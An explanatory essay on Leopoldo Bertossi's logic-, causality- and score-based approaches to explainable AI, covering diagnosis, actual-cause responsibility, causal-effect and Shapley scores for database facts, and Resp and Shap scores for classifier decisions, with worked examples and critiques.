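# Leopoldo Bertossi's case for logic-based, score-based and counterfactual explainable AI

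## What Bertossi argues, and the theories of explanation behind it

Explainable AI is research into how to tell people why an AI system produced a particular result. Leopoldo Bertossi, an emeritus professor of computer science at Carleton University in Ottawa, argues that the field should build on work that AI researchers began decades ago on logical reasoning, cause and effect, and diagnosing faulty systems.

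Bertossi trained as a mathematician in Chile. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2026), he has published since the 1990s on logic and on databases that contain data that violates their own rules, including how to "repair" such a database with the smallest possible change. His interest in explaining machine learning came later. In *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning* (2020), he traces it to the academic network of the company RelationalAI, which he joined after a year as a senior computer scientist at the company.

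That survey is the earliest of five main texts. Lecture notes for two sessions of the Reasoning Web summer school followed. *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning* (2021) reuses the survey's title and adds logic programs. *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the 2022 school, states the argument most broadly. In 2023 Bertossi also gave a tutorial, *Attribution-Scores in Data Management and Explainable Machine Learning*, at the database conference ADBIS and published a paper with the same title. The most recent text is *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (May 2026). Bertossi dedicated it to the memory of Joseph Halpern, who helped found the theory of causation that the paper uses.

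### A refused loan

Most of these texts open with the example of a client applying for a bank loan. The bank represents the client as a record of feature values: name John, age 18, plumber, income 70K, living in Harlem, debt 10K, basic education. Bertossi calls such a record an entity. A classifier, a program the bank has usually trained on earlier applications, takes the entity and returns a label, here 1 for refusal and 0 for approval. John is refused and asks for an explanation.

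One kind of answer is an explanation score, a number for each feature value that measures how much the value contributed to the label. In the 2020 survey's example, the client is five years old, and the value "5" for Age could well get the highest score. Such an explanation is local, meaning it applies only to that one client.

A black-box method finds the scores using only the classifier's inputs and outputs, by feeding it altered copies of John's record and noting the label each one receives. An open-box method also uses the classifier's inner workings, such as the branches of a decision tree or the coefficients of a regression. Bertossi mostly starts from the black-box case, which he treats as the worst case. Suppose the classifier approves a copy of John aged 25, and also a copy who earns 80K and lives in Brooklyn. These are counterfactual versions of John, meaning copies with some values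 changed that receive the other label. They hint at an answer to John's question, and most of the theory below is about turning such hints into a definition.

### The argument

Bertossi starts his argument with history, pointing out in the 2022 lecture notes that AI researchers studied explanation long before the current "new wave". He adds that the new methods build, "or can be seen as building", on the older ones. This qualification makes the claim much easier to defend, because the older concepts only have to describe what a recent method does, whether or not its inventors had read the literature on diagnosis.

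Bertossi also holds that counterfactuals underlie the useful notions of explanation. In the 2021 notes, Bertossi gives the typical question as "What would happen if we change ...?", and causal scores answer it quite directly, by making the change. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory and divides a joint gain among players, is less obviously counterfactual. But computing it involves comparing what a group achieves with and without a given player, which is why Bertossi mentions its "counterfactual flavor" in the survey.

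Bertossi thinks current methods lack reasoning. He writes in the 2022 notes that in general they "do not explicitly appeal to reasoning", by which he means stating in logic which counterfactuals are of interest, deriving their properties and comparing them. For example, John cannot learn from a score for Age whether he could get the loan while still 18, because that depends on which counterfactual versions exist. The criticism seems fair for methods that only return scores, but it is too broad for the whole field, since Bertossi describes in the same notes a line of research that derives explanations by logical inference.

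The last premise is that domain knowledge should shape the scores. A classifier can take a record with age 6 and marital status "married" as input, but no such client exists, and a score that averages over many such records partly measures how the classifier treats people who cannot exist. Bertossi made this point in the 2020 survey and, in the tutorial paper three years later, still found little research on it. The premise about reasoning is relevant here. Bertossi argues in the 2021 notes that with a logical specification one can add a rule that excludes married six-year-olds, whereas with an ordinary procedural program one would have to change the code.

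Bertossi is not rejecting the newer methods. The 2022 notes describe "some new forms of explanations" as possibly more ad hoc for different kinds of AI systems, which reads more as "made to fit one kind of system" than as an insult. The tutorial slides apply the term to an open-box score for one set of loan data. Bertossi's strongest wording is about the causal-effect score for databases, which Bertossi helped to propose. The survey says its definition "may look rather *ad hoc* and arbitrary", then gives a better justification for it. The Shapley value, by contrast, is "firmly established in game theory". It would therefore be wrong to describe the dispute as one between causality and Shapley.

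The premises also do not determine which score is best. Bertossi concedes in the survey's final remarks that researchers still need to work out what a good explanation is. The Shapley value came from a list of properties that people wanted for coalition games. A list made for explanations might lead to a different score that nobody has found yet.

### Diagnosis as restoring consistency

Ray Reiter, an AI researcher who wrote papers on logic with Bertossi in the 1990s, proposed consistency-based diagnosis in 1987. The method aims to find which component is at fault when a system malfunctions.

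Bertossi explains it with a two-gate circuit. An AND gate, A, takes the inputs a and b and produces x. An OR gate, O, takes x and a third input, c, and produces the output d. A working circuit computes (a AND b) OR c. In the example, a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, so the output should be 1, but the circuit returns 0.

A description of the healthy circuit is of no use here. It contradicts the observation, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. The way out is to make the description conditional:

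- if A is not abnormal, then x equals a AND b;
- if O is not abnormal, then d equals x OR c.

These rules don't specify what an abnormal gate does, so specialists call them a "weak model of failure". They also allow gates to fail but not wires, which is a modelling choice.

Assuming that both gates are normal brings back the contradiction. Assuming that only O is abnormal removes it, because the model no longer determines d from x and c. The set {O} is therefore a diagnosis, meaning a set of components whose assumed failure makes the model consistent with the observation. If only A is abnormal, the contradiction remains. The value of x is then unconstrained, but c is still 1, and a working OR gate must return 1 if any of its inputs is 1.

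Assuming that both gates are abnormal also restores consistency, so {A, O} is a diagnosis too, but it includes A unnecessarily. {O} is a minimal diagnosis, meaning that no proper subset of it is a diagnosis. A system can have several minimal diagnoses of different sizes. For example, one gate might explain a fault alone, while two others explain it only together. The diagnoses with the fewest components are the minimum diagnoses.

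Abduction is a much older idea, which Bertossi traces back through the philosopher C. S. Peirce to Aristotle. An abductive explanation has to entail the observation, whereas an explanation in Reiter's approach only has to be compatible with it. For example, given a breathless patient and the rule that Covid-19 leads to breathlessness, one abduces Covid-19 by using the rule backwards. In explainable AI, abduction has become the search for sufficient explanations, which are small sets of feature values that guarantee the label whatever the other values are. Bertossi leaves abduction out of the 2026 paper because others have studied it much more than consistency-based diagnosis.

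### Actual causes and responsibility

As far as John's bank knows, its classifier works as intended. The bank wants to know which parts of the input caused the output, and Bertossi uses Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causality to identify them.

Under the simplest test for causation, the "but-for" test, something is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) gives a standard case where the test fails. Two arsonists each drop a match in a forest, and one match is enough to start the fire. The forest would still have burned if only one of them had dropped a match, so the test implausibly counts neither arsonist as a cause. Halpern and Pearl's theory counts both as actual causes.

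Bertossi shows how this works for a classifier with four features that take the values 0 and 1. The entity is (1, 0, 0, 1), and its label is 0. The example fixes the labels of five entities:

| Entity (x1, x2, x3, x4) | Values changed | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | none | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | x1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | x2 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | x3, x4 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | x2, x3, x4 | 1 |

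Changing x1 alone changes the label, so x1 = 1 passes the but-for test and is a counterfactual cause. Changing x2 alone does not change the label, nor does changing x3 and x4 together. But changing all three does, so x2 = 0 is an actual cause. Its contingency set consists of x3 = 0 and x4 = 1, the values that must also change for a change in x2 to affect the label.

The definition requires that the contingent changes not alter the label by themselves. Without this condition, one could change any irrelevant feature together with x1, see the label change, and call the irrelevant feature a cause.

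Some causes are plainly stronger than others, and Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, extended the theory to degrees. The responsibility of an actual cause is

1 / (1 + size of its smallest contingency set),

and anything that is not an actual cause has responsibility 0. Their example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, every supporter's vote was decisive and has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes have to switch before any single vote becomes decisive, so each has responsibility 1/6. The eleven shares then add up to more than 1. This is no mistake, since, as Halpern's later review *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) stresses, degrees of responsibility do not behave like probabilities.

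In the four-feature example, changing x1 alone changes the outcome, so x1 has responsibility 1. Changing x2 requires two other changes to have this effect, so x2 has responsibility 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3. This assumes, as Bertossi states, that no smaller contingency set exists. The table covers only five of the sixteen possible entities, and if changing x3 alone had been enough to make x2 decisive, x2 would have responsibility 1/2. In John's case, age has responsibility 1 because a copy of him aged 25 gets the loan. His income has responsibility 1/2, provided that neither the higher income nor the move to Brooklyn is enough alone.

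These numbers call for some caution because they depend on what the analyst allows to change. Bertossi notes that if x3 must always be 0, one can declare it exogenous, meaning closed to intervention. Then x2 remains a cause only if it has a contingency set that doesn't include x3.

The black-box version also misses some distinctions that the original theory can make. Suppose that Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first. Only Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter, and Halpern and Pearl can capture this by including in the model which rock hits. With only the inputs (who threw) and the output (whether the bottle broke), the case is identical to that of the arsonists, and each throw gets responsibility 1/2. No value on a loan application takes effect before the others, so this limitation probably matters little for John.

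### Where diagnosis and causality meet

Bertossi's 2026 paper connects the theory for systems that fail with the theory for systems that work by treating diagnosis as a classification problem. The "entity" consists of the circuit's observed values, which are fixed, and one switch per gate, which can be changed between 0 for normal and 1 for abnormal. The "classifier" is the conditional model of the circuit together with a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical formulas can all be true at once. It returns "yes" if the entity is consistent with the model and "no" if it is not.

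When both switches are 0, the classifier returns "no". Flipping the OR gate's switch changes the answer to "yes", so the abnormality of O is a counterfactual cause with responsibility 1. Flipping the AND gate's switch alone doesn't change the answer, and O can't serve as a contingency set for A because flipping O's switch changes the answer by itself. A therefore has responsibility 0, and the causal analysis agrees with the diagnosis.

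Proposition 1 of the paper generalises this. A component C is an actual cause with minimal contingency set G exactly when C and G together form a minimal diagnosis. If they form a minimal diagnosis, G alone cannot restore consistency, but adding C does, so G is by definition a contingency set for C. The converse also requires that adding components to a diagnosis always gives another diagnosis, which holds for weak models of failure.

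It follows that a component's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal diagnosis that contains it. Researchers can therefore use responsibility to rank suspect components, and use diagnosis algorithms to study causes. Bertossi and Babak Salimi had already used a link of this kind in 2017 to obtain algorithms and complexity results for explanations in databases.

This result is the best evidence for the claim that the older theories fit together. Reiter was thinking about broken devices, and Halpern and Pearl were thinking about what "cause" means, yet the two approaches pick out the same sets of components. The match is somewhat less surprising because Bertossi wrote the definition of actual cause used in the proposition, adapting Halpern and Pearl's definition to diagnosis. But his version uses the same contingency test as the four-feature example, so he did not tailor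 it to get the result.

Bertossi also goes in the opposite direction and explains a classifier's label by diagnosis. He treats the other label as the expected one and asks which input values are "faulty", where calling a value faulty means flipping it. This works well in simple cases, but the general equivalence does not carry over. A classifier need not behave like a weak model of failure, since one change can flip the label and a further change can flip it back. Suppose that changing x3 alone flips the label, changing x3 and x4 together does not, and changing x2, x3 and x4 together does, while x2 has no effect alone or with x4. Then x3 and x4 form a minimal contingency set for x2, but the three together are not a minimal diagnosis because x3 alone is already one.

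The paper is also limited to propositional logic, where every feature, component and label is either true or false, but features such as John's age and income can take many values. Bertossi writes that extending responsibility to such features "is not trivial", and he expects similar difficulties for the connection with diagnosis.

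## Scoring the facts in a database that make an answer true

Bertossi's surveys cover databases before classifiers, and databases are the easier case. Each row of a table records a fact, and a query is a logical formula that is true or false given those facts. The query therefore specifies exactly how the input determines the output, so there is no need to guess a causal model. Bertossi calls this formula "still a relatively simple model" compared with those that causality researchers usually study.

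Azúa and Bertossi (2025) point out in *The Causal-Effect Score in Data Management* that the causal structure here links a query's input to its output inside the computer and does not describe causes in the real world. If a query lists John as a lecturer, the cause is a row in the course table, not the department's decision to hire him.

### Causes of a query answer

Alexandra Meliou and other database researchers at the University of Washington brought actual causality to databases. *WHY SO? or WHY NO?* (Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2009) uses the example of a personalised news feed. A user gets five stories about Indianapolis and wants to know why there are so many. The causes are three of the user's keywords. The one for database conferences brings in three stories, and "Purdue" and "Movies" bring in one each. The user might also ask why there are not more. The answer is that the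 user has no keyword for the Indy 500 race, and adding one would raise the count to eight.

Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause depends on the intermediate steps between cause and effect. A database system can compute the same query in several ways, and the causes of an answer should not depend on which one it uses. Meliou and colleagues therefore adapted the definition so that only inputs count as causes. Bertossi mostly considers monotone queries, which never change from true to false when facts are added, so only deletions matter.

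In Bertossi's standard example, table R contains the pairs (a,b), (c,d) and (b,b), and table S contains a, c and b. The query is true if there are x and y such that S(x), R(x,y) and S(y) all hold. Two sets of facts make it true. The first is S(a), R(a,b) and S(b), and the second is S(b) and R(b,b), with b as both x and y.

- S(b) has responsibility 1, because both ways need it and deleting it alone makes the query false.
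- R(a,b) has responsibility 1/2. Deleting R(b,b) leaves the query true, and then deleting R(a,b) makes it false. The same goes for S(a).
- R(b,b) also has responsibility 1/2, with R(a,b) as its contingency set.
- R(c,d) and S(c) have responsibility 0, since they would need S(d), which isn't in the table.

### Three paths from a to b

Responsibility works less well on another of Bertossi's examples. The facts are the six edges of a graph, and the query checks whether there is a path from a to b. The graph has three separate paths from a to b, which are the direct edge a→b, a two-edge path through c, and a three-edge path through d and e.

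Making the query false requires deleting one edge from each of the three paths. Any edge must therefore be deleted along with two others, so all six edges have responsibility 1/3. Bertossi finds this counterintuitive, because the direct edge connects a and b by itself, while the others connect them only in combination with other edges.

Babak Salimi, Bertossi and colleagues proposed the causal-effect score in 2016 to deal with such cases. One pretends that each fact is in the database with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The score of a fact is then

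P(query true, with the fact forced in) − P(query true, with the fact forced out).

Forcing the direct edge into the database makes the query true. Forcing it out makes the query false only if both other paths are broken, which has probability 3/4 × 7/8 = 21/32, so the direct edge scores 21/32, or 0.65625. An edge on the two-edge path matters only if the path's other edge is present and the other two paths are broken, so it scores 1/2 × 1/2 × 7/8 = 0.21875. An edge on the three-edge path matters only if the path's other two edges are present and the other two paths are broken, so it scores 1/4 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 0.09375.

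The probabilities are used only for averaging, since the actual database is not uncertain. The reason for choosing 1/2, which makes the definition look arbitrary, comes from game theory.

### Facts as players in a game

Ester Livshits, Bertossi and colleagues applied the Shapley value to databases by treating facts as players. A set of facts wins 1 if it makes the query true and 0 if it does not. If Q(A) stands for what a set A wins and n is the number of facts, the Shapley value of a fact t is

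Σ |A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n! × [Q(A with t) − Q(A)],

where the sum runs over all sets A of the other facts. This is the probability that t is the fact that makes the query true when the facts arrive in random order.

The Shapley value of the direct edge is the probability that neither of the other paths is complete when that edge arrives. The two-edge path is complete by then with probability 1/3, the three-edge path with probability 1/4, and both with probability 1/6, so the value is 1 − 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/6 = 7/12. The same kind of count gives 2/15 for each edge of the two-edge path and 1/20 for each edge of the three-edge path. *Causality-Based Scores Alignment in Explainable Data Management* (Azúa and Bertossi, 2025) gives matching decimals for the graph.

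| Edge | Responsibility | Causal-effect score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the one-edge path | 1/3 | 0.656 | 0.583 |
| On the two-edge path | 1/3 | 0.219 | 0.133 |
| On the three-edge path | 1/3 | 0.094 | 0.050 |
| Sum over all six edges | 2 | 1.375 | 1 |

The Shapley values add up to exactly 1, which follows from one of the four axioms that define the Shapley value. It is the only way of dividing a gain that satisfies all four. The other three are that interchangeable players get the same share, that a player who never contributes gets nothing, and that a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of the player's shares in each.

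Livshits and colleagues also proved that the causal-effect score equals the Banzhaf index, an older measure of power in voting. The index is the fraction of all sets of the other players in which adding a given player turns a loss into a win. When every fact is present with probability 1/2, all sets of the other facts are equally likely, so the two definitions compute the same average. Bertossi says this gives the causal-effect score "a more fundamental or historical justification". The equivalence does explain the choice of 1/2, which amounts to counting every set once, and the Banzhaf index has its own axioms. But the index's usefulness in the study of voting is only weak evidence that it explains query answers well.

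### What exact scores cost

The number of sets to average over doubles with every added fact, so trying them all is infeasible for a real database. Livshits and colleagues worked out when there is a faster method for conjunctive queries, which ask whether certain facts are all present, provided that no table appears twice in the query. The answer depends on whether the query is hierarchical, meaning that for any two variables, either no condition mentions both or the conditions that mention one include all those that mention the other.

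- "Some x, y and z with R(x,y) and S(x,z)" is hierarchical. Both conditions mention x, while y and z appear in one each. The Shapley value of a fact takes polynomial time in the size of the database.
- "Some x and y with R(x), S(x,y) and T(y)" is not. The conditions on R and S mention x, those on S and T mention y, and neither pair includes the other. Computing the Shapley value is #P-hard.

The proof of hardness uses a counting problem. Suppose R lists the points on the left of a diagram, T lists those on the right, and S lists the lines between them. A selection of points makes the query false exactly when no line joins two selected points, and counting such selections is known to be #P-hard. Azúa and Bertossi prove the same division for the causal-effect score, even when the facts have different probabilities. Bertossi reports that computing responsibility exactly is also intractable in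 general.

The Shapley value is much easier to approximate than to compute exactly. For any fixed conjunctive query, including the hard ones, a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can use sampling to get within any chosen percentage of the value with high probability. However, Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025) note in *Shapley Revisited* that practical implementations seem to be challenging.

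### Facts that depend on one another

All the scores so far allow any fact to be deleted, regardless of the others. Real databases have integrity constraints, rules the data must satisfy, and Bertossi shows how they change responsibility. In his example, a department table lists John under Computing, and a course table has two rows for courses John teaches there, COM08 and COM01. The query asks who teaches a course, and John is one of the answers. Each course row has responsibility 1/2, because deleting it removes John from the answers only after the other row has been deleted.

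If a constraint requires everyone in the department table to teach a course in that department, deleting both course rows means that John's department row must be deleted too, because he would have no course left. The smallest contingency set for each course row then grows from one fact to two, and the row's responsibility falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The department row isn't a cause, since the query doesn't use it, but Bertossi suggests that one might call it a latent cause because every contingency set includes it.

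A constraint can also remove causes. Suppose the query is instead for people who are in a department and teach a course there. Without the constraint, the department row has responsibility 1 and the course rows have 1/2. With it, the course rows are no longer causes, because making one of them decisive would require first deleting the department row, which already removes the answer. This seems right, since under the constraint everyone in the department table teaches a course there, so the second half of the query adds nothing. But for some queries, adding certain constraints makes even deciding whether a fact is a cause NP-complete.

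Azúa and Bertossi make a similar repair to the causal-effect score by replacing the independent coin flips with any probability distribution over possible databases. The distribution can reflect constraints, correlations or differences in how reliable the sources are. For the three-path graph, they try a distribution over only four possible versions of the graph. The edge c→b then scores 0.55 instead of 0.219, because with probability 0.55 its partner a→c is present and no other path is complete. The edge a→c scores only 0.15, because c→b is often missing when no other path is complete. Every score in the table treats these two edges of the same path alike, but here their scores differ by more than a factor of three. The new ranking is useful only if the probabilities are more than guesses.

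The causal-effect score also suits queries that return a number. In a table whose values add up to 17, a row with the value 10 has a causal effect of 10 on the sum, and a row with the value 1 has an effect of 1. Responsibility would give both rows the same score, because deleting either one changes the total.

### When the scores disagree

Many users only want to know which facts matter most, so differences between scores are harmless to them if the ranking is the same. The causal-effect score and the Shapley value give the same ranking on the three-path graph, but Azúa and Bertossi show that they do not always agree.

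One of their examples uses the hierarchical query above, "R(x,y) and S(x,z)". For x = a, there is one fact in R and two in S. For x = b, there are two in R and four in S. The causal-effect score ranks an S fact for a (19/256, or 0.074) above an S fact for b (15/256, or 0.059), and responsibility gives the same order, with 1/4 and 1/5. The Shapley value reverses this order, with 0.060 for a and 0.067 for b, because it gives more weight to very small sets of facts. When few facts are present, an S fact for b is more likely to be decisive because it can pair with either of two facts in R.

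Responsibility and the causal-effect score can rank facts differently. For the non-hierarchical query "R(x), S(x,y) and T(y)", Azúa and Bertossi give a database in which one fact has higher responsibility than another (1/3 versus 1/4) but a lower causal effect (about 0.13 versus 0.19).

Azúa and Bertossi also state a theorem that divides conjunctive queries without repeated tables into those for which these two scores always agree and those for which some database makes them disagree. The second half of the theorem looks too strong. Its basic counterexample uses the query "R(x,y) and S(x)" and the facts R(a,a), R(a,b), R(b,a), S(a) and S(b), where S(a) can't be deleted. Azúa and Bertossi give R(b,a) a responsibility of 1/2. But R(b,a) becomes decisive only after both R(a,a) and R(a,b) are deleted, so its responsibility is 1/3, the same as that of R(a,a), and the example no longer shows the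 scores disagreeing. The theorem would need a different counterexample here, if there is one.

### Choosing by axioms

Bienvenu and colleagues argue that Shapley's axioms do not settle which score to use when rankings differ. They say the axiom about sums of games makes no sense for yes/no queries, because two true queries would add up to 2 and no such query has the value 2. They also question the axiom that the scores must total 1. Under this axiom, adding one relevant fact changes the scores of all the others. For example, adding a fourth path, of two edges, to the graph lowers the Shapley value of the direct edge from 0.58 to 0.49, although that edge connects a and b just as well as before.

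This last complaint is less convincing to anyone who wants a counterfactual explanation. With a fourth path as backup, the direct edge matters less to the answer, and its responsibility also falls, from 1/3 to 1/4.

Bienvenu and colleagues keep the axioms about interchangeable and irrelevant facts and add two about minimal sufficient sets. A minimal sufficient set is a set of facts that makes the query true but would no longer do so if any fact were removed. Other things being equal, a fact should score higher if the minimal sufficient sets it belongs to are smaller, and also if it belongs to more of them. The Shapley value and the causal-effect score meet both requirements, but responsibility violates both.

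A family of simpler measures they propose does too. In the most natural one, a fact gets 1/k for every minimal sufficient set of size k that contains it. In the three-path graph, edges score 1, 1/2 or 1/3 depending on their path, and adding a fourth path would not change these scores. Computing the measure takes polynomial time for all conjunctive queries, including those for which the Shapley value is #P-hard, because a minimal sufficient set can't have more facts than the query has conditions.

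The measure is also a Shapley value, for a game in which the value of a set of facts is the number of minimal sufficient sets it contains. This is probably the strongest point against treating the usual Shapley score as the only principled choice, since the axioms fix how to divide the value among the facts but not how to define it. Under the simple measure, a fact that suffices together with any one of three others scores 3/2, which is oddly higher than the score of a fact that suffices alone, though other weights in the family avoid this.

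Bertossi and Pardal (2025), in *Sufficient Explanations in Databases and their Connections to Database Repairs*, instead treat responsibility as a measure of how necessary a fact is and add a separate score for how sufficient it is. This score is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal sufficient set that contains the fact. In the three-path graph, the edges again get 1, 1/2 and 1/3. On this view, the direct edge is no more necessary than the others, as its responsibility score indicates, but it is more sufficient, which explains the intuition that it matters more.

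A fact has a positive sufficiency score exactly when it is an actual cause. Every minimal set of deletions that makes the query false includes at least one fact from each minimal sufficient set. Bertossi and Pardal also show how to compute the sufficiency score efficiently for conjunctive queries without repeated tables.

But sufficiency can't replace responsibility. In the example with tables R and S, the smallest minimal sufficient set consists of S(b) and R(b,b), so both facts get a sufficiency score of 1/2. Only responsibility shows that the answer depends on S(b) and would still be true without R(b,b).

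## Scoring the feature values behind a classifier's decision

A database fact is either present or absent, so it can change in only one way, while John's age can change in dozens. Changing his age to 25 would get him the loan, and this alone gives his age a responsibility of 1, even if the bank would refuse him at every other age.

Bertossi, Li and colleagues (2020) show in *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* how a responsibility score can mislead. A bank refuses Alice a loan. Among millions of past customers, a clerk finds one who got the loan and differed from Alice only in being born in Luxembourg. Changing Alice's place of origin to Luxembourg therefore changes the label, so her place of origin is a counterfactual cause with responsibility 1. It is a poor explanation, because the bank also refused almost everyone else who differed from her only in place of origin.

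### Averaging over the alternatives

The remedy is to average over all the values a feature can take. The simplest version is the Counter score. If L(e) is the label of entity e, with 1 as the bad outcome that needs explaining, then

Counter(e, F) = L(e) − E[L(e′)],

where e′ is a random member of the population with the same values as e for every feature except F. For a refused applicant, this is the probability that a random value of F gets them the loan. If one such applicant in 10,000 comes from Luxembourg, Alice's place of origin scores 0.0001.

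Counter is 0 for any feature that cannot change the label alone, so the Resp score adds contingency sets. Suppose Alice is 30 and the bank would refuse her even if nobody had checked her credit history in the past week. It would also refuse her at 35, but at 35 and with no recent checks she would get the loan. The number of checks is then an actual cause, with her age as its contingency set. One finds a feature's Resp score as follows:

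1. Compute Counter. If it is above 0, it is the Resp score.
2. Otherwise, change one other feature in any way that leaves the label at 1, compute Counter for the altered entity, and divide by 2. In general, divide by 1 + the number of features in the contingency set.
3. If every result is 0, change two other features, then three, and so on. Stop at the first size that gives a positive result, and take the largest result of that size.

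Oddly, the stopping rule can raise a feature's score when one way of getting the loan is removed. Suppose half of all applicants come from places other than Alice's, and any of these places would get her the loan if she were also 35. Her place of origin still scores only 0.0001, because changing it to Luxembourg gets her the loan without a change of age, and the search stops there. If the bank refused the Luxembourg copy as well, the search would go on to her age and the score would rise to 1/4, which is 2,500 times as high.

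### Revealing features one at a time

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced the Shap score in 2017. It is the Shapley value applied to the feature values of one entity. The worth of a set S of features is

v(S) = E[L(e′)], where e′ is a random entity with the same values as e for the features in S.

If someone learns John's feature values one by one, in random order, the expected label starts at the average over all applicants and ends at John's own label. The Shap score of his age is the average amount by which the expected label changes when his age is revealed. The scores of all his features therefore add up to L(e) − E[L], the difference between his label and the average label.

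A small classifier shows how the scores differ. It returns 1 if x1 is 1 and at least one of x2 and x3 is 1. The entity being explained is (1, 1, 1), and all eight possible entities are equally likely. The example is not from Bertossi's papers, but the numbers follow from the definitions.

| Feature | Responsibility | Resp | Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 1/2 | 11/24 |
| x2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
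| x3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 5/8 |

Setting x1 to 0 changes the label, but a random value of x1 is 0 only half the time, so its Resp score is 1/2. Changing x2 changes the label only after x3 has been set to 0, so its score is 1/2 divided by 2, or 1/4. For Shap, a random entity gets label 1 with probability 3/8, which leaves 5/8 to divide among the features. Learning x1 first raises the expected label from 3/8 to 3/4, and learning it second or last raises it from 1/2 to 1. With the Shapley weights, x1's Shap score is 1/3 × 3/8 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 11/24.

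Bertossi and colleagues prove an exact link between Shap and Counter. When a feature comes last, all the others are already known, so the change in the expected label equals the feature's Counter score. A feature comes last in one out of every n orders, where n is the number of features, so the last level of Shap equals Counter divided by n. This level contributes 1/6 to x1's Shap score of 11/24. It contributes nothing for x2 and x3, whose Shap scores come entirely from cases where other features are still unknown. Resp instead gives x2 and x3 credit by changing other features.

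### The population behind the scores

Both scores require a probability distribution over the population, which nobody knows exactly. Bertossi and colleagues considered two substitutes. The product distribution keeps the observed frequency of each feature value but treats the features as independent, so it assigns a nonzero probability to unrealistic records, such as a married six-year-old. The empirical distribution uses only the records in the data set, so it preserves correlations but assigns probability 0 to every unseen record.

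Resp fails on the empirical distribution because measuring the effect of changing only Alice's age requires records that match hers in every other feature, and there are usually none. The paper gives an upper bound for 10,000 records with 30 features of 10 values each. It allows contingency sets of up to eight features, although an explanation that needs eight other changes would be useless. Even so, the chance that a random entity has any non-zero Resp score is at most about 1 in 5,000. (The paper's figure is ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error.) The bound overstates the difficulty because it assumes that all 10³⁰ possible entities are equally likely, whereas real applicants resemble one another.

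Unlike Resp, Shap works on the empirical distribution, at least for small sets of features, because many records match them. But computing Shap exactly on the product distribution is #P-hard. Bertossi and colleagues therefore used the product distribution for Resp and the empirical one for Shap, which makes their comparison of the two scores hard to interpret.

The choice of distribution can reverse a ranking of feature values even when the scoring method stays the same. *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning* (Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues, 2024) uses a classifier that returns 1 when at most one of x, y and z is 1. The entity being explained is (0, 0, 0), and x and y are each 1 in half the population. If z is 1 in three quarters of the population, z gets a Shap score of 0.25, and x and y get 0.19 each. If z is 1 in only a quarter, z gets 0.08,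 and x and y get 0.15 each.

They leave the same analysis of Resp to future work, but the Resp ranking also reverses in this example. The Resp score of z is half the probability that z is 1, so it falls from 3/8 to 1/8, while the scores of x and y stay at 1/4.

Cifuentes and colleagues tested how much this matters on California housing data. They reduced every feature to two values and trained a decision tree on 70% of the data. They then estimated the feature frequencies from repeated samples and checked whether the Shap ranking could change within the resulting margins of error. With five samples of 12.8% of the data each, the full ranking was uncertain for 10 of 20 test entities. The three highest features were more stable and were uncertain for only 4 of the 20, even with samples of 6.4%. The calculation assumes independent features, which is unrealistic for housing.

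Averaging, which rightly reduced the importance of Luxembourg, can also hide a decisive feature. In the three-feature example, suppose x1 is 0 in only a tenth of the population. Its Resp score drops to 1/10, below the 1/4 of x2 and x3, although x1 is still the only feature that can change the label on its own. The Shap ranking also reverses, with about 0.09 for x1 and 0.12 for the others.

### The 2020 experiments

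Bertossi and colleagues tested the scores on credit data from the company FICO, which had held a public contest for explaining credit decisions. The data cover 10,459 applicants, each described by 23 features, and the label is whether an applicant will fall more than 90 days behind on a payment. The classifier has two layers of logistic regressions, and the first layer scores ten groups of related features. An existing open-box explanation for this model picks the two groups that contribute most to the risk and then up to two features from each.

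The classifier rated 1,020 applicants in the test data as high risk. To limit the computation, the researchers allowed contingency sets of at most one feature, which left 101 applicants with no Resp explanation. They then compared the top four features under each method using the Jaccard coefficient, the number of features two lists share divided by the number in either list.

| Methods compared | Mean Jaccard coefficient |
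|---|---|
| Resp and open-box | 0.276 |
| Shap and open-box | 0.213 |
| Resp and Shap | 0.263 |

The numbers do not support the paper's introduction, which describes Resp as "very close" to the open-box explanation. Two lists of four features have a coefficient of 0.14 if they share one feature and 0.33 if they share two, so a typical pair shares fewer than two. Resp has the higher average, but Shap shares at least one feature with the open-box list slightly more often, for 88.5% of applicants against 86.8%. Resp's rate is lower because some applicants have no Resp explanation. Among the rest, it is about 96%.

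Resp and the open-box method most often rank the same feature first, the number of months since the last credit inquiry, which is the better evidence that the two methods are close. Shap never ranks it first. But Bertossi and colleagues attribute Shap's result to the empirical distribution, in which applicants with any given value of this feature split fairly evenly between good and bad outcomes. They expect the effect to disappear with a more realistic distribution.

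The open-box explanation is also a doubtful standard. The researchers had to re-implement the model because its published description was incomplete and the online demonstration did not seem to follow it. They also criticise the open-box method because, for one applicant, it ranks two features about late payments above an external risk estimate. Raising that estimate from 61 to 81 would change the label, but changing either of the other two features alone would not. Resp finds the decisive feature because it looks for such changes. If this makes Resp better than the open-box method, agreement with that method cannot be the measure of an explanation's quality.

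The paper acknowledges that no benchmark for explanations existed, yet concludes that Resp can give "similar or better quality". It treats the greater variety of Resp's top features as an advantage, arguing that customers should get individual explanations. Variety is weak evidence of quality, because picking features at random would produce even more of it.

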